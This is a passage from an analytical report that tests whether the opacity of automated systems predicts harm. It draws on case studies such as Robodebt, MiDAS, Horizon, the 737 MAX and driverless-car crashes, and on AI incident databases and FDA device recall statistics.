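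By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded the money and paid A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. In June 2026, Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Many can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a false debt contributed to the death. Payments are expected to start at the end of 2026, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, and the last may not arrive until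 July 2028.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and let independent experts examine their business rules. These measures might well have stopped Robodebt early, since an expert like Whiteford could have recognised the mistake from one sentence about averaging. But whoever read that sentence would have needed to know how people on benefits earn their money, and to be free to publish what they found.

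### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake with income and a worse one about intent. In October 2013 it began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The lawsuit summarised in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions* alleges that MiDAS spread a claimant's income evenly over each quarter. Someone who earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $400 every week, so their truthful claims for the remaining nine weeks would look suspicious.

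A discrepancy started the process, but the findings of fraud came from "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency had written. A later ruling in the same case, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes how they worked and calls the system "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire and made a finding of intentional fraud if she didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also stated that she had not meant to give false information. The program could not test whether someone had intended to deceive.

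Patti Jo Cahoo, one of the people who sued, had stopped collecting benefits in 2013. The following year the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she no longer read carefully because she wasn't claiming anything. Because she didn't respond, the agency determined in 2015 that she had committed fraud and billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

The agency had received advice that might have helped her. Its consultants suggested that the form explain what the agency suspected and make clear that a reply was required. They also wanted an examiner to review the system's recommendations. The agency's new form did not warn people that silence would count as fraud, and it removed facts about the accusation that the old form had included. But the consultants also urged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to make fraud findings.

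The state's completed review of MiDAS reversed 85% of 40,195 fraud findings made by computer alone, or about 34,200 (Michigan Public, 2017). News reports often give an error rate of 93%, but that figure, from Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), covers only the first batch of cases the state checked.

The reversal rate was lower when staff had taken some part in the decision. About halfway through its review of some 28,000 such cases, the agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had checked that year, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The Associated Press (2017) gave the figure as about 44%. Staff may have caught some mistakes, although the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Staff involvement was still a poor safeguard, because staff could apply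 the same logic trees as the computer, which treated a claimant's silence as fraud.

Reading the rules would not have exposed every fault. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records suggesting that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed because of a failure in importing data. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reported that a February 2016 state audit criticised several parts of the $47 million system, including the way it approved and paid benefits before denying the same claims.

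Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency turned off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after about 22 months. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In 2023 an appeals court ruled that the agency's supervisors were not liable for damages because their procedures had not violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

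The agency wrote the rule that caused the harm and could read it at any time, but the claimants needed to see it. For many of them, one sentence on the form would have been enough.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in every subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the estimates to be too generous, so it used a formula to decide what share of a school's pupils could receive each grade:

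share = (1 − r) × c + r × (c + q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's recent pupils who got the grade, q is the share of this year's pupils predicted to get it based on their earlier exam results, and p is the same prediction for the recent pupils. The variable r is the share of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available.

Suppose 10% of a school's recent pupils got an A in history, when their earlier results had predicted 12%. This year's pupils all have earlier results available, and these predict 17%. The formula gives 10 + 17 − 12 = 15%. In a class of 20, the top three pupils in the teacher's ranking get an A, and the fourth gets a lower grade regardless of how good her work was.

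The formula aimed to keep results in line with earlier years, nationally and at each school. This suited the regulator better than the pupils, who wanted grades that reflected their own ability. A brilliant pupil at a school with a history of poor results was especially likely to be graded too low. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates because statistics about so few pupils are unreliable, and this helped private schools, which teach more small classes.

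Nearly 40% of the A-level grades announced on 13 August were lower than the teachers' estimates. After four days of protests, the government let pupils keep their teacher's estimate if it was higher. This inflated grades, and more than a third of entries got an A or A*, compared with about a quarter the year before.

Ofqual had consulted the public on its general approach in the spring, but it published the full formula only on results day, in a technical report of more than 300 pages. The Royal Statistical Society had offered expert help in April, then objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted the experts to sign. Earlier disclosure would have given statisticians time to point out the effect on small classes and unusual pupils. It might not have changed the outcome, since Ofqual later told a parliamentary committee that it had known about the risk to outstanding pupils at weaker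 schools. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which reviewed the episode in 2021, noted that all four UK nations had tried such a model and abandoned the results. Even a readable formula would have lacked the information about individual pupils that only an exam could provide.

### The control law in the 737 MAX

The deadliest of these eight failures involved one of the shortest rules. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. If the pilot corrected this and the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds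 later.

The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS, the software that automatically lowered the nose, used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, the crash that Günther and Kasirzadeh discuss, that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. Indonesian investigators reported in 2019 that it had probably been set incorrectly during a repair. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose, and the captain raised it more than twenty times to counter it before the aircraft hit the sea.

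The pilots had never heard of MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. In 2016 the company had asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, to agree to the omission. By then Boeing had extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far as in the original design. A congressional inquiry reported in 2020 that important FAA officials did not know about these changes. MCAS was therefore opaque to pilots and to part of the FAA, although some Boeing engineers could read its control law.

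Telling pilots about MCAS would have helped, but it is hard to say how much. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew met the same fault, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, and landed safely without knowing what MCAS was. Boeing described MCAS to airlines within two weeks of the Lion Air crash. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 and killed 157 people. That crew also switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the tail by hand.

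Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days, and the United States kept it grounded for 20 months. The corrected software compares both sensors, does nothing if they disagree, and acts only once for each high reading. An engineer reviewing the original rule might have proposed these changes in an afternoon if they had also known how often such sensors fail and how little time a pilot would have.

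The two crashes killed 346 people. The failure was so severe because the rule had control over a full airliner, which is evidence against any version of the severity claim that ties the worst damage to complex models.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon, the accounting software that the British Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999, did a job that anyone can understand. It added up each branch's transactions to work out how much cash and stock should be there:

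shortfall = what Horizon recorded − what the branch counted

The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, make up any shortfall from their own money. It prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting.

Horizon subtracted correctly, but its figure for the cash a branch should have could be wrong. In 2015, for instance, a subpostmaster in the Scottish town of Dalmellington tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze and she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so she appeared to have lost £24,000. The High Court ruled in 2019 that Horizon had contained many such bugs, and that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied it, could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing.

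A change in the law made these errors harder to expose. Until 2000, English prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A subpostmaster could obtain such evidence only from the Post Office or Fujitsu, and a court was unlikely to order its release unless the subpostmaster could already point to something wrong. Some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting because they had signed off figures they couldn't explain.

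More than 900 people were convicted in cases that relied on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. The Post Office's own prosecutions continued until about 2015. In 2021, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or to disclose what it knew. An Act of Parliament overturned most of the rest in 2024. In 2025, the first volume of the public inquiry's report concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

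Horizon was a large program, so giving a shopkeeper its source code would have achieved little. Fujitsu's log of known errors and its detailed record of what had happened in each branch would have been far more useful to a defence lawyer. The case supports the correction claim for secrecy more strongly than any of the others, but it gives no reason to think that a neural network would have been worse.

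### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefit case is often cited as a disaster caused by an algorithm, and a learned model did play a part. From 2013 the tax authority used a risk model to score applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority reported in 2020 that the model used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an indicator, and found this unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff were not told why an application had scored highly.

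A repayment rule ruined families. Parents had to pay part of the cost of childcare, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority reclaimed the entire year's benefit. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 and the state covered 90% of it, a parent received €10,800 and had to pay the remaining €1,200. If she could prove paying only €1,000 of her share, her real costs were €11,800. Under a proportionate rule, she would have kept 90% of that, or €10,620, and returned €180, but the tax authority demanded all €10,800.

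The model influenced which families came under suspicion and put more of that burden on people without Dutch nationality, while the rule determined how much each of these families lost. If officials had chosen families at random but kept the rule, they would have discriminated less but ruined families just as badly. A proportionate rule would have kept most of the debts small, although the discrimination would have continued if officials had used the same model.

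Many victims were also never selected by the model. The best-known group, about 300 families, came under suspicion because investigators believed their childminding agency in Eindhoven was helping parents commit fraud. It is therefore hard to estimate what share of the harm the model caused, and no inquiry has produced a reliable figure.

Tens of thousands of parents were affected. Officials and judges knew about the repayment rule, and the country's highest administrative court upheld it for years before changing its interpretation of the law in October 2019. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. Publishing the risk model would probably have revealed the use of nationality sooner, but it would not have changed the repayment rule, which lawyers could already read.

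### Two driverless cars

The software in a driverless car includes neural networks that recognise objects and human-written rules for what to do next. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the seconds before the crash in a 2019 report.

| Time before impact | What happened |
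|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and other |
| 1.2 seconds | The software identified an imminent collision, and a programmed one-second delay began |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow |

The learned part of the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg. A written rule made this much more dangerous, because the software discarded an object's earlier path whenever its classification changed, and so kept losing the evidence that she was moving across the road. The designers had also not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

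Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard at false alarms. A second rule allowed only gentle slowing if even hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. If it had braked at its permitted maximum of 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software identified the danger, and the brakes had responded instantly, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour by simple arithmetic, and she might have survived.

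Uber's engineers knew about both rules and relied on the operator to step in, but she was watching a television programme on her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board named her inattention as the probable cause, and criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to assess safety risks. Uber stopped its road tests after the crash and later removed the delay.

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi, which braked but ran over her. The taxi stopped, then pulled over towards the kerb with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

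Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out why a Cruise car had moved while a woman was under it. Exponent reported in 2024 that the software had mistaken the crash for a collision with the side of the car and had lost track of the woman. The programmed response to a minor side collision was to clear the lane, which is sensible after a scraped door but dangerous when someone is under the car. Cruise's recall changed the software so that cars would stay where they were after a similar crash.

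In both crashes, a technically opaque component made a recognition error that led to severe harm through a rule an engineer could have stated in a sentence. An outside reviewer who saw "wait one second before emergency braking" would surely have asked why. Neither company had to show such rules to anyone before putting its cars on the road.

Accident reports may, however, attribute too much of the harm to readable parts, because those are the parts that anyone can describe. Investigators can explain a one-second delay, but they can say much less about why a network classified a woman with a bicycle first as a vehicle and then as something else. Hindsight adds to the problem, because once we know how a crash happened, the fatal rule stands out from thousands of others that looked just as reasonable to the people who wrote them.

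Cruise also withheld information after the crash. It did not mention in its first written report to the federal safety regulator that the taxi had dragged the woman, and it later admitted filing a false report. California regulators suspended its driverless permits on 24 October, partly because they believed it had misrepresented how safe its cars were.

### How long correction took

The eight cases differ enormously in how long the harm went on.

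| Case | Step that did most of the damage | Who could read it at the time | From first known harm to a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Spreading income evenly over the year | Officials and the Ombudsman | Over 4 years |
| MiDAS | Treating silence as fraud | The agency and its contractors | About 22 months |
| Exam grades | Fixing each school's share of each grade | Ofqual, then everyone on results day | 4 days |
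| 737 MAX | Trusting one sensor | Boeing | Over 4 months |
| Horizon | Treating a wrong balance as proof of a debt | Fujitsu and, in part, the Post Office | About 15 years |
| Dutch benefits | Reclaiming a whole year's benefit | Officials and judges | Over 5 years |
| Uber | Delaying emergency braking | Uber | About a day |
| Cruise | Pulling over after a crash | Cruise | About 3 weeks |

Eight notorious cases are far too few to test the correction claim, and the systems did very different kinds of harm. The cases appear to contradict the claim, since the two driverless cars, which contained the most complex models, were off the road within days or weeks, while systems that relied on a subtraction and a division by 26 harmed people for years. But the type of harm may explain the faster response to the cars, because an injury in the street attracts police, witnesses and cameras whatever software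 was driving.

The exam grades suggest another reason for the differences. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning, and each could compare the result with a teacher's estimate. Subpostmasters with shortfalls had nothing to compare them with, and the Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. Robodebt recipients were also accused individually. In both of these cases, the people in charge first assumed that the person had done something wrong, and weak rights of appeal made that hard to challenge.

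Several of the systems' owners also stood to gain from mistakes. The Australian government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so a false debt looked like progress towards that goal. Plaintiffs in Michigan alleged that an agency fund had grown by about $152 million in four years. By contrast, Uber and Cruise could only lose from a crash, and Boeing's shareholders lost billions when regulators grounded the 737 MAX.

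## Counts of failures across many systems

Several organisations have collected thousands of failures, far more than the eight notorious cases, but these collections are still a weak basis for testing the frequency claim. Like official inquiries, they leave out the systems that worked, and they miss many failures that nobody reported.

### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to send in news articles, court filings and other reports. Its editors group reports of the same event into one incident. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the database and noted that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

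Editors of the AI Incident Database mainly consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). They usually leave out routine breakdowns, laboratory demonstrations and studies that report a pattern but no identifiable event. A crash is therefore easier to include than a slight bias spread over thousands of decisions.

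The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects reports of AI failures automatically. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those tagged with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition. Language models then identify incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could have. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A scandal that stays in the news for years could therefore be counted as many incidents.

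AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) has the widest scope. It began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Agarwal and Nene report that it held 1,009 incidents and 411 broader issues by September 2024 (*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, 2025). Some of these, such as smog from gas turbines at a data centre, have little to do with any system's decisions.

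These collections often leave out systems that apply plain rules. The OECD, like the AI Act, counts a system as AI only if it "infers" how to generate its outputs, so Robodebt's averaging formula would probably not qualify. A news story that described such a formula as a benefits error, without mentioning AI, would also not get the tags needed for inclusion.

The AIID is less strict. Its early collection was "intentionally broad in nature" and included a stock-market crash caused by a trading algorithm. Its founders saw no clear line between algorithms and intelligence. Coders using one scheme for its cases record separately whether an AI system was involved, which the instructions say is sometimes difficult to decide. Even so, Atherton and McGregor warn that the database may under-represent harms "unfolding as ordinary administration". Robodebt, Michigan's logic trees and the Dutch repayment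 rule fit that description fairly well.

AIAAIC accepts cases involving plain rules, but its collection has a different bias. In its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC expresses particular interest in cases where "actual or perceived opacity" contributed to a controversy. Asking for opaque failures brings in more of them, however common they are, so nobody can use the collection to test whether opacity goes with failure.

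### What happens before a failure is counted

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages a failure must pass before it becomes a database entry. Somebody must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition. The pass rates multiply, so if 80% of the failures that reach each stage pass it, 0.8⁶ = 26% enter the database, but if half pass each stage, only 0.5⁶ = 1.6% do.

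A shocking answer from an American chatbot is likely to be recorded as a failure, because it spreads online and the company responds in public. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit score that penalises applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can afford to fight it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the problem.

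Opacity could either raise or lower the chance that a failure is counted. Claimants who don't know that software made a decision can't report the software, so secrecy hides harm. But a black box that ruins lives makes a better headline than a wrong formula in a form, and an editor looking for AI may never see the story about the formula.

### The same counts with different failure rates

Suppose organisations use 1,000 opaque systems and 10,000 simple ones, and a database contains 10 failures of opaque systems and 5 of simple ones. Dividing failures by systems gives 1% for the opaque group and 0.05% for the simple group, which makes opaque systems look 20 times as likely to fail. This is right only if the same share of failures reaches the database from both groups. Otherwise,

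true ratio = 20 × (share of simple failures reported / share of opaque failures reported)

Each row below fits the same 15 entries.

| Opaque failures reported | Simple failures reported | Opaque failure rate | Simple failure rate | Opaque rate divided by simple rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
| 25% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 4 |
| 100% | 5% | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 100% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |

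In the third row, 100 simple systems failed but only five of those failures became known, so the two kinds of system are equally reliable. If reporters also missed three-quarters of the opaque failures, as in the second row, the opaque systems fail four times as often as the simple ones. Critics and defenders of black boxes could therefore both cite this database accurately.

Counts from real databases are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many systems of each kind are in use either. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. Waymo publishes such a measure, the mileage of its cars, but few other companies publish anything similar.

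The number of systems would be a crude measure of exposure, since one system may make a thousand decisions and another a billion. The choice of measure matters, as Mengesha and colleagues show for conversations in which Americans turned to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They found two such incidents in the AIID for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Working mainly from figures published by OpenAI, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million such conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. But the number of these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from roughly 60% to 33%.

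The number of incidents grew sixfold while the typical conversation probably became safer. This estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's, and Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use rose while harm per use fell at only about 59%.

New reporting laws may not supply the missing figures. The AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the authorities to combine or publish the reports.

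### What analysts record as the cause

We can't compare failure rates, but we can ask what went wrong in the cases that came to light. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children (1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID). They assigned each incident one main cause, the one closest to the harm.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
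|---|---|---|
| How people deployed, designed or governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| Behaviour of the model | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

The most common cause, with 398 incidents, was a system breaking the norms of its setting, such as a chatbot discussing adult topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Official inquiries similarly found that people's choices about how to use a system caused more of the recorded damage than errors inside a model.

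The coding is less certain than it looks in the table. When two researchers independently classified a sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on causes scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. By convention, that is just enough for tentative conclusions. Coders could disagree, for example, about a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore that mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, after which armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues classified this as a failure of the model, but they blamed its severity on the lack of any human check before the police responded, so another coder could reasonably have put it in the first row.

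News reports, like accident reports, also make human choices easier to see than faults inside a model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is not enough to establish, for example, whether a model became biased because of the instructions a company gave to the people who rated its answers. Some of the 779 deployment failures may also have had a technical cause that nobody outside the company could have identified.

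Larger comparisons of causes are difficult because the databases have no common scheme for classifying incidents. The AIID hosts several schemes, including one for technical causes and one for types of harm, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) builds its own list of causes from 202 privacy and ethics incidents in AIAAIC. AIAAIC invites reports about opacity, so even a large share of opaque systems among those incidents would be weak evidence that opacity predicts harm.

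### Whether any database records opacity

Of the incident databases, AIAAIC comes closest to recording whether a system was opaque. Agarwal and Nene compared its fields with the AIID's and found that only AIAAIC had one for transparency. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) lists this field among the issues that a case raises, so it seems to record complaints about transparency rather than how opaque the system was. Robodebt could therefore be recorded as a transparency case even though its calculation was simple.

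According to *Transparency & Explainability*, an online guide to AI risks, an MIT classification scheme that a researcher has applied automatically to the AIID has a category called "Lack of transparency or interpretability". This category is also a type of risk, so a crash caused by an opaque model would more naturally go under another heading.

None of these schemes separates secrecy from technical opacity or records who was unable to see what. A researcher could add this by hand, noting for each failure whether the model was short enough to work through and whether operators, regulators and the people affected had access to it. They would also need the same facts about similar systems that had not failed. If 60% of both groups were technically opaque, technical opacity would not predict failure in that sample, however many of the failed systems were opaque.

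### Cancelled public systems

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) counted cancellations of government systems rather than incidents. By asking experts and searching public documents, they found 61 automated systems that agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or dropped. Their definition covers any technical system that helps or replaces human decision-making, so it includes simple rule-based systems. The list includes both Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS.

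The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each cancellation, so most systems appear under more than one of these headings.

| Factor | Systems |
|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical investigation by the media | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
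| Critical review by an official body | 12 |

The categories do not include opacity, but secrecy affected how the problems became public. Few people knew that many of the systems existed until journalists wrote about them. Of the 31 systems that agencies had already put into use, 17 ended after critical media coverage and 18 after a government review or legal challenge, with some systems counted in both groups. These figures are consistent with the correction claim as it applies to secrecy, since outsiders can't challenge a system they have never heard of.

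These cases don't show that secret systems last longer than public ones. Redden and colleagues didn't compare them with systems that agencies kept, and they found the cases partly through the media, so media coverage may look more important than it is. Another 18 of the 61 were bans or moratoriums that the researchers classed as pre-emptive, mostly on facial recognition, so many of these systems may never have harmed anyone in the places that banned them.

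An agency can also drop a system partly because of an evaluation it arranged itself, without waiting for a scandal. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, which predicted where burglaries would happen, and their review informed its decision to stop using the system.

Redden and colleagues recommend that governments publish registers of the automated systems they use, as Amsterdam and Helsinki do. They want this mainly for public debate and oversight, but a complete register would also give researchers the comparison group they lack.

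### Recalls of medical devices

The total number of AI systems is better known for American medical devices, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of those it has authorised. It also records recalls, in which a company withdraws or corrects a product that breaks the rules. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), which doesn't require a company to test them on patients first.

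Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched the two sets of records in November 2024 for *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). Companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of validated devices were recalled, for example, about 10% of the others would be. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Another possibility is that their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault.

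All of these devices use AI, so opacity can't easily explain why some did better than others. Within the group, whether a device was tested on clinical data appears to matter. But a company that runs a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways. Lee and colleagues could also count only the validation that appeared in public summaries.

A 2026 analysis of 903 AI devices is less conclusive. Companies had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days of authorisation. At any given time, a device whose record lacked information on clinical studies was an estimated 1.39 times as likely to face its first recall as one with published studies. The interval, 0.84 to 3.52, includes both no effect and the 2.8 that Lee and colleagues reported, although their figure compares odds rather than rates over time. The statistical method also pulls weak effects towards zero, which may partly explain the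 smaller estimate. The two studies used largely the same devices, so they are not independent evidence. Together they make a benefit from validation plausible, but its size remains uncertain.

Neither study included devices without AI. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) included them.

| Group | Devices | Recalls | Recalls per 100 devices |
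|---|---|---|---|
| AI devices | 878 | 162 | 18 |
| Other 510(k) devices | 167,864 | 43,100 | 26 |
| Software-related devices | 3,071 | 9,639 | 314 |

On these figures, AI devices look somewhat safer than other devices and about 17 times safer than those that involve software. Neither conclusion follows.

The table counts recalls, not recalled devices, and one device can have many. In the data that Lee and colleagues used, recalled AI devices averaged three recalls each. The groups have also been on the market for different lengths of time, since most AI devices are recent. If every device had two recalls per 100 years on the market, a group that had been on the market for an average of 4 years would show 8 recalls per 100 devices, while a group with an average of 15 years would show 30.

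The way Chen and colleagues selected devices would also push the software figure up, however safe software-related devices are in general. They found these devices partly by searching for the word "software" in recall records, including the stated reason for the recall. A device could therefore enter the group because a company had recalled it, and reliable software that nobody recalled was likely to be left out.

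The products also differ, because the other 510(k) devices include physical equipment that can crack or arrive in faulty packaging. Chen and colleagues list 866 recalls for packaging alone. Such faults are often visible, whereas a hospital may need hundreds of cases with known outcomes to notice that an AI system misses slightly more tumours than it should. A low recall rate could therefore mean few faults or few discoveries, so knowing the number of devices solves only half of the problem in the worked example.

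The causes of the recalls are more informative than the totals. Software faults accounted for 46% of AI recalls and 9% of the others, which is unsurprising because AI products consist largely of software. The companies' list of causes has no entry for opacity, but the company was still investigating the cause in 23% of AI recalls, compared with 9% for other devices and 6% for the software-related group. This difference is consistent with the correction claim if faults in learned models are harder to trace. It could also arise if the AI recalls were more recent, and the published totals don't include the dates needed to tell which explanation is right.

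## Conditions that strengthen or weaken the link

The recall records can't show whether opaque medical devices fail more often, but devices with no reported clinical validation had higher odds of a recall. Validation may therefore be a moderator, a condition that makes the link between opacity and harm stronger or weaker. The table compares twelve systems on this and several other possible moderators. "None known" means accounts of the case mention no such check or safeguard. Times run from the first known harm to a halt or repair. If nobody knows when the harm began, they run from the system's release.

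| Case | Technical opacity | Secrecy | Outcome validation before use | Target | Working appeal or override | Scale | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None | From recipients | None known | Poor | Weak | 433,000 people | Over 4 years |
| MiDAS | None | From claimants | None known | Poor | Weak | 40,195 automatic fraud findings | About 22 months |
| Horizon | Some | High | None known | Sound, but badly computed | Weak | Over 900 convictions | About 15 years |
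| 737 MAX | None | From pilots and some regulators | None known for this fault | One sensor's reading | Difficult | 346 deaths | Over 4 months |
| Kidney formula | None | None | Partial | Sound, but badly adjusted | None known | Over 21,000 patients | Over 20 years |
| Boston lead-test alert | None | None | None after the edit | Sound until the edit | None known | 176,708 missing alerts | 850 days |
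| Hospital cost score | Unknown | High | For cost only | Poor | None known | National | Unknown |
| Epic sepsis model | Low | High | By the vendor | Poor | Staff could ignore it | Hundreds of hospitals | About 5 years |
| Cruise taxi | High | High | None known for this fault | Wrong type of crash | None | One serious injury | About 3 weeks |
| Waymo and school buses | High | High | None known for this fault | Unclear | None known | 2,895 vehicles | Over a year, still under review |
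| Swedish mammography | High | Some | Randomised trial | Sound | Radiologist reads every image | Trial of 105,934 women | No fault reported |
| ACAS Xa | High | Low | Simulation | Sound | Pilots can override | Airliners since 2025 | Faults found before service |

The two systems with no reported harm in use are both technically opaque, which doesn't fit the frequency claim. But both underwent unusually demanding tests, and most of the other systems are in the table because they failed. On severity, the 737 MAX killed the most people and Robodebt affected the most, and both ran on readable rules. A neural network with the same reach, however, might have done as much damage or more.

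The evidence that opacity delays correction is mixed. The kidney formula took longest to correct, although it was neither secret nor complex. Horizon and the Epic model were the next slowest, and both were largely secret. All five faults that lasted more than two years occurred in systems without thorough outcome validation, but so did several that ended sooner.

A table of chosen cases can suggest which conditions affect the link between opacity and harm, but it is not enough to estimate their effects. Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and twelve cases cover at most twelve of them. The conditions also tend to occur together, since an agency that hides its formula may also make appeals difficult. Each condition therefore needs separate evidence.

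### Whether the system works at all

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that people who debate the fairness or explainability of AI often assume that it works. They started with more than 800 entries in the AIAAIC incident repository and kept 283 in which a failure of AI or data-driven technology had reportedly caused the harm. They sorted these failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems that appear only after deployment, and false claims about what a product can do. A simple formula can fail in any of these ways. The 283 cases don't show what share of deployed systems are broken.

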